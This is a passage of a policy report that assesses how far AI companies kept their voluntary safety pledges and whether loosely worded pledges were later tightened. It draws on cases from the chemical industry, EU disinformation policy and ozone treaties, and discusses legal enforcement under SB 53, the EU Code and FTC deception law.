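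In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review also asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reports of flaws and public reporting. The companies' brief replies might have been expected to overstate their compliance, but her findings largely agree with the later scores.

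### Who published a framework after Seoul

The deadline for publishing the safety frameworks promised at Seoul was the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

In August 2024, METR compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 it counted twelve policies, having added those of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, whose policy was a draft.

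Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either among the twelve, though both could argue that they had published something.

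*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found in November 2025, nine months after the deadline, that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not kept the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) still counted twelve published frameworks.

This is the clearest breach of any joint AI pledge so far, because outsiders could establish it without interpreting a qualifier or seeing inside a company. The precise wording made the breach visible, but neither sponsor had any way to penalise it.

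Publishing a document was also easier than keeping the rest of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported soon after the deadline that most of the original sixteen companies had not kept every part of it. Its examples included Meta and xAI, although both appear on METR's list of companies with frameworks.

### What the frameworks contain

In March 2025, METR checked the twelve frameworks for the thresholds and stopping rules promised at Seoul, among other elements.

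| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards for released models | 11 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 10 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |

Twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) published a framework. Six (30%) had thresholds along with conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The only element all twelve frameworks shared was a procedure for changing them.

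The companies also used different types of threshold. Anthropic's threshold for biological and similar weapons compared what people with basic scientific training could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Meta's depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that gave attackers the same help, Meta could conclude that its own model enabled nothing unique and stayed below the threshold, while an equally capable model would cross Anthropic's. Microsoft used qualitative levels of risk, xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores, and Cohere concentrated on risks to its business customers, such as insecure code.

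Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These grades compare the frameworks with a demanding outside standard, so a low grade doesn't mean a company broke its Seoul promise.

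A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. A joint text containing only what all twelve companies already promise could score no more than Cohere's 8%. This roughly measures how little the companies could agree on if each insisted on its existing policy.

The grades also help test the rival explanations for loose wording. Each company wrote its own framework, so the need to agree with other companies can't have directly caused any loose wording in it. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

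| Area | Best practice across all companies | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Immature science can explain the last row, where even the best practices score poorly, but it doesn't explain the governance scores well. A company doesn't need a scientific advance to appoint an executive risk officer or give its internal auditors a role. Anthropic scored 75% on having such an officer, but the median company scored 0%, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. Companies seem to leave these governance measures vague because they are unwilling to commit to them or haven't given them much attention.

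The frameworks have since become fuller. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated theirs as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It still found that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. The timing suggests that the law did more than the Seoul pledge to bring about the latest improvements.

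### Two attempts to show a breach

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a longer one at the end of April. In an open letter that August, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them. It told TIME that it had shared the model with outside testers, but that the British government's AI Security Institute received it only after the release.

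The critics had a good case that Google had ignored the purpose of the pledge, but they could point to little in the text that it had violated. The Seoul pledge sets no deadline for publishing information about any particular model, and its qualifiers let each company decide whether to involve outside testers or governments. The White House pledge requires a report on each significant public release, but it has no deadline either, and Google could argue that an experimental model was not yet a full release.

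If the pledge had required a report on the day of release, Google would clearly have broken it, unless experimental models were exempt. If it had allowed 30 days, Google would have met the deadline, and people could have argued instead about whether the short report was good enough.

Anthropic, by contrast, changed its own promise. In February 2026 it issued version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse the change.

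Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, whose rule for stopping makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. Critics could therefore argue that version 3.0 conflicts with that rule. But the commitments also let a company change its approach if it explains the change, and the duty to stop applies only once the company itself judges a risk too high. Critics can't point to a breach unless Anthropic makes that judgement and carries on anyway.

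Anyone checking compliance would also have to establish which version of the policy applied. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them numbered 3.0 or higher. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that some companies' commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

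Anthropic attracted criticism partly because its earlier promise was clear enough that people noticed when the company dropped it. A company that had promised only to "consider" pausing could have made the same decision without revising its pledge. Exact wording can therefore damage a company's reputation more than vague wording, even when neither leads to a proven breach.

Breaking a promise may soon cost a company money as well. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The threat of fines makes an exact promise more credible, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer loose wording such as "may consider".

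### What would companies have done without signing?

A high score doesn't show whether a pledge changed anything. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to compare each company's conduct before and after, or compare the signatories with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues had neither comparison. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to clarify what the companies changed because of the pledge.

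Companies clearly earned some of the points for work they did before signing. The researchers searched for anything companies had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, and some evidence was older. Salesforce got its point for protecting children because it belonged to a task force on child abuse material, according to a 2019 source, which dates from four years before the company signed.

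Companies earned other points for things they would probably have done anyway. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. All 16 also got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. More than 200 organisations joined the consortium when the government launched it in 2024, and most had never signed the White House pledge.

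A pledge may have had an effect even if a company scored low. For example, a company that went from no testing to some testing might still fail an indicator that required it to cover all five areas of risk.

The Seoul pledge offers better evidence of an effect because its main commitment had a deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before they signed, so those can't be attributed to the pledge. But most of the other companies published theirs in the months before the French summit or within weeks of it, and several, including G42, Naver and Nvidia, had faced much less public pressure to write one than the leading developers. Drafts of the EU Code, which called for similar documents at the time, also had an influence, but the deadline is the most plausible explanation for so many frameworks appearing together. After it passed without consequences for the companies that missed it, METR's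 count did not rise again that year.

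## Case histories: whether loose pledges are later tightened

Defenders of loose pledges often admit that the first text is weak but argue that it is a worthwhile start. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the 2023 White House commitments "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding rules. On this view, reluctant companies accept an easy baseline that someone later makes precise.

Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, added a legal reason for starting with promises. American judges had blocked a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish data about political advertisements, on the grounds that it compelled speech. A law forcing AI companies to open their data and models to outsiders could face the same objection, but companies can still agree to do so voluntarily.

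Critics reply that a loosely worded pledge may never be tightened. A company that has signed can tell legislators that a law is unnecessary, and a company with a poor record gets the same credit as a careful one. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, feared instead that a toothless pledge would anger Congress and lead to badly designed laws.

The AI pledges are too recent to show whether loose pledges are later tightened, but older agreements on chemical pollution, online disinformation and the ozone layer have run long enough to be useful evidence.

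### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme its members ratified in October 1989 and were all required to join.

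The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, which covered procedures and left the results to each company. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. The association had never expelled anyone for falling short, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because competition law often restricts how far an association can punish members for breaking a joint agreement.

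King and Lenox tested the programme using federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same part of the industry. The firms that joined tended to be large and well known. They were dirtier than comparable firms outside the programme and improved more slowly.

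The finding of slower improvement is less certain than the others, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, though they were more confident that it did not help.

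Firms choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that themselves affect pollution. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for this by using reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. If local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, for instance, joining becomes easier for Dow as a whole, but its Louisiana plant has no new reason to pollute less. They found that membership didn't reduce a plant's pollution, and their final estimate was that it raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

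Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn outside attention to firms that hadn't joined. If so, the critics are right that a loose pledge can shelter its weaker members, although the public benefited from the extra pressure on non-members.

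The association did eventually tighten the programme. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member, and the audits began in 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so membership no longer set a company apart.

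Criticism seems to have helped too. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's study with a direct role in the reforms. In 2002, when the study was attracting attention again, the industry was already saying that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*.

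The tighter version doesn't seem to have worked much better. The published version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after certification began. It used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

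King is more optimistic and cites research suggesting that the reforms helped. But the 2005 article on environmental management that King relies on came out when certification was only starting, so it can't have measured its results.

A likely reason for the disappointing results is that the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but don't set the goals themselves. The reform therefore made the procedure easier to verify but still let each company decide how much to pollute. The Joint Commitment could have similarly disappointing results if its auditors check companies only against their own internal standards.

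Outside audits can do more than this. According to Vidovic and colleagues, the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001, a similar international standard, found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others did. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 chemical industry facilities still undergo audits. It also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but without a comparison with non-members, we can't tell how much the programme contributed.

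The American nuclear industry had a more successful programme, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, they faced little competition, and a federal regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely and have no comparable American regulator.

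### The EU's disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 to stave off heavier regulation, according to *Facebook, Google, Twitter urged by EU to do more against fake news* (Foo, 2020). The *Code of Practice* was loosely worded. For example, signatories recognised the importance of efforts to "intensify and demonstrate the effectiveness of efforts to close fake accounts", a pledge that seems hard to break.

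The Sounding Board (2018), a panel of media, academic and civil society representatives, objected to the draft before the companies signed. It found "no clear and meaningful commitments", no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement.

The formal reviews reached similar conclusions. European media regulators, quoted in Statewatch's *Assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, found the measures too general and the signatories too few. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), which covered the first year, found that the code had increased public scrutiny of the platforms but that they still disclosed too little, according to the EEAS's *EU assesses the Code of Practice and publishes platform reports*. Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, concluded that it was time "to go beyond self-regulatory measures",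 as quoted by EU Neighbours South.

The Commission then issued detailed guidance in May 2021, and 34 signatories presented a new code in June 2022 with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Companies had to report figures for individual countries. According to the European Commission, the signatories were aiming for official recognition under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law that makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. The 2018 text therefore led to a more exact one within four years, but the regulator's guidance and a new law helped bring about the change.

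Each company could still choose which measures to accept. Twitter had signed before Elon Musk bought it in late 2022. A few months later, it was the only major platform to submit an incomplete report (The Irish Times, *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says*, 2023). It left the code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the responsible commissioner, replied that "obligations remain" (DW, *Twitter leaves voluntary pact on fighting disinformation*, 2023). The DSA would apply to Twitter whether or not it belonged to the code, so its departure mattered less than leaving a pledge not backed by law.

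The companies that stayed didn't fully comply either. *But did they really?*, a study of the first reports under the new code, found that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had left out data or supplied figures that weren't robust. According to *Big Tech isn’t doing enough to fight disinformation, EDMO says* (Desmarais, 2025), the European Digital Media Observatory judged that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were still doing too little in early 2024. The code's numbered measures and required figures at least made these gaps easy to identify.

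In January 2025 the signatories asked for the code to become part of the DSA system. The text hardly changed, according to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation website, but auditors would check compliance from 1 July. At this point the platforms dropped many of the measures they had accepted in 2022. The table uses figures from Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025), which counts the measures accepted by eleven Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok services.

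| Subject | Measures accepted, 2022 | Measures accepted, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Access and support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Public website about the code | 154 | 139 | −10% |
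| Joint task force | 66 | 63 | −5% |
| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

Some of these cuts were reasonable. TikTok and Google's advertising service each dropped all 24 of their measures on political advertising because they no longer accepted political advertisements. Without those 48 measures, the overall fall is 27%.

The companies' other cuts are harder to excuse. They mostly kept the duties to attend meetings and maintain a website, but gave up many of those that involved outsiders such as fact-checkers and researchers. LinkedIn dropped all its fact-checking measures as not "proportionate to the risk profile" of the service, a phrase much like the qualifiers in the AI pledges. YouTube and Google Search also dropped theirs, saying they had other ways for people to check facts. TikTok kept some fact-checking measures only on condition that similar services did the same, so one company's withdrawal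 could lead to another's.

The prospect of audits is a plausible cause, but the politics of fact-checking had also changed. That same month, Meta announced that it would replace fact-checkers with user-written notes, starting in the United States, though it kept most of its European measures for the time being. The count weights trivial and expensive measures equally, so it can't show exactly how much protection Europeans lost.

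The remaining measures now have some legal weight. The European Commission says full adherence may count as an appropriate way of reducing risk under the DSA. But *Accountability in name only* (2026) surveyed expert fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and found that they were still peripheral and had little idea how their work affected platforms' decisions. The first reports under the new arrangement cover only the second half of 2025, so it is early to judge the audits.

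The code's history suggests that the wording of AI pledges can be tightened, but that companies may then commit to less. The code's loose promises became exact and then auditable, but companies could choose which commitments to accept, and they accepted fewer once someone was going to check their compliance.

### From Vienna to Montreal

The best case for starting with loose wording is the effort to protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to take "appropriate measures" against human activities likely to damage the layer, and to cooperate "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities". This wording is about as loose as anything in the AI pledges. The convention required no cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in aerosols, refrigerators and foam that scientists suspected of destroying ozone.

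Governments knew they disagreed about how to control CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict their use in aerosols, as several of them already did. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. It already had one, and its factories could still increase output under it. Each side was proposing a rule that would require little change at home. Since they couldn't agree, they left controls out of the 1985 Vienna Convention but resolved to keep negotiating, aiming to adopt a protocol on CFCs in 1987.

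They met that date with the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which covered five CFCs and three halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little had ten more years. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol, which made it costly to stay out. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer ones. In 1992 they moved the end date up to 1996.

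The convention gave governments a forum and a timetable, but much of the pressure came from elsewhere. Two months after Vienna, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. When the delegates met in Montreal, nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible, so the discovery probably mattered mainly because it caused alarm. American producers also faced the prospect of strict national rules that wouldn't bind their foreign rivals. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, publicly backed international limits.

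Advocates of loose first texts often cite the Montreal Protocol because it worked. The 1992 climate convention had the same design, with general duties first and a protocol later, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets only for developed countries, and global emissions kept rising. A few large producers could develop substitutes for CFCs, whereas almost every business burned fossil fuels.

Like CFCs, AI has few producers. But CFC makers could switch to selling a substitute, while AI companies have no similar product that would let them give up the dangerous activity. The Seoul pledge set a deadline only for publishing safety frameworks, and the companies left the French summit without a stricter joint text.

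### The safety framework: from Seoul to law

One duty in the AI pledges, to write a safety framework, quickly became law. The EU Code included it 14 months after the Seoul summit, and California's SB 53 made it compulsory for the largest developers two months later.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | EU Code, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Companies that signed | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
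| Who can read it | The public, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office in full; the public gets a summary if the risks require it | The public, with redactions |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
| Rule for stopping | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalty | None | Fines for breaking the AI Act itself | Up to $1 million per violation |

The order of events alone doesn't show that the pledge produced the law. The EU Code is probably linked to the Seoul commitments. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, officials must encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches", and the Seoul commitments were the most prominent international text. The Code's framework also has the same main parts: thresholds set by the company, safeguards, and a rule against going ahead if the risk is unacceptable. But the drafters could have taken most of these from Anthropic's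 2023 policy or OpenAI's, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they came from Seoul.

In February 2024, before the Seoul pledges, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write a "safety and security protocol". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it that summer, soon after promising frameworks at Seoul, although the bill also imposed other duties and exposed developers to lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

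Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped much of this and focused on disclosure. According to its findings, major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers reported enough. Legislators therefore built on the companies' existing practice, whatever its origin.

The Seoul commitments probably helped indirectly by making that practice more common. When a dozen companies already do something, lawmakers can require it more easily, and a company has more trouble claiming it is impossible.

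This partly supports the first-step argument. The duty that moved into law was already the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check. California made it compulsory and required companies to publish significant changes, with reasons, within 30 days. SB 53 and the EU Code both tightened procedure, as the chemical industry had done, but left the hardest judgement, where to set the thresholds, to each company instead of setting a common limit. SB 53 also omitted the rule for stopping, and the EU Code's wording on what the public may read is looser than Seoul's.

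### Information sharing: still a promise to work on it

Information sharing has made much less progress. In the White House fact sheet of July 2023, which CNAS reproduces, the companies "commit to sharing information" with one another and with governments, civil society and academics. But in the White House's detailed text from the same month, they commit only to "work toward" sharing it, as they did later at Seoul.

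Nonnecke expected a lot from this commitment. The companies faced shared risks they couldn't manage alone, and four of the first seven signatories had set up an industry forum within days of the White House announcement. But the compliance scores showed that joining a forum was much easier than sharing anything through it.

The Paris Call, which the Dutch government published under the title "Paris Declaration", came more than three years after the first pledge and is more specific about what is worth sharing. It covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm, and lists channels between companies and governments, between governments, and between companies. But it only describes policy makers, researchers and developers as "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". In the more detailed passage, the signatories only "recognize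 the value" of sharing this information, so a company could agree with the whole text without ever sending a report.

The law now includes a narrower duty to report incidents to governments. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code also sets deadlines for incident reports. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to warn its rivals.

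This duty has lagged behind the framework for good reasons. A company can write a framework on its own, but to share information it needs a recipient it trusts, an agreed format and some protection for secrets. A warning also helps competitors and embarrasses the company that sends it, and lawyers worry that some of these exchanges could break competition law. Exact wording would solve only part of this. A sponsor who wanted progress would also have to give companies somewhere to send reports and a reason to send them.

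### Treating a broken pledge as deception

A pledge may have some legal force even if nobody turns it into law. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers. Nonnecke argued that the White House commitments would help it do so, because model tests and published reports would give the agency documents it could use as evidence.

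The FTC needs to show that a company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it mattered to their choices. The agency has used this power against companies that broke promises about privacy. Snapchat, for example, told users that their messages would disappear, although recipients could save them in several ways, and it settled with the FTC in 2014. The FTC did not need a special privacy law because the company had made a false factual claim.

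The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that publicly promises to have outside experts test its models, continues to advertise the promise and doesn't do the tests. But the vaguer the promise, the weaker the case:

- A promise to report on safety tests with each significant release gives the agency something to compare with the company's conduct, although the company could dispute what "significant" means.
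- With a promise to test "as appropriate", the agency would need evidence, such as internal emails, that the company never considered testing at all.
- A promise to "empower trust and safety teams" is so general that the company could call it puffery, the legal term for boasts that no reasonable person would rely on.

The FTC would also struggle to show that an ambiguous pledge had misled anyone if the company had said publicly that it was following the weaker of two reasonable readings. It would have a better case if the company let customers believe the stronger reading while privately following the weaker one, because a claim can mislead even when one of its readings is true.

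Exact wording wouldn't remove every obstacle to FTC enforcement. The companies made these promises to governments, and ordinary customers may never have heard of them or chosen a chatbot because of them. A company that makes a sincere promise and later changes its mind is also not necessarily being deceptive if it tells people. Even if the FTC wins, it usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

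The FTC must also be willing to bring the case. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations from the Biden years to ensure they didn't unduly burden AI innovation. An FTC whose leaders answer to the president may be reluctant to pursue companies over a pledge that the president announced with them. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws and are more independent of the White House. No case based on any of the four pledges appears to be on record.

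The Joint Commitment may offer the simplest test so far. If a company says publicly in January 2027 that it has hired an outside auditor but it hasn't, the FTC or a state could prove the statement false without interpreting any qualifiers. If the company has hired an auditor but given it almost nothing to examine, the statement would be true, and a deception case would depend on what customers reasonably took "auditor" to mean.
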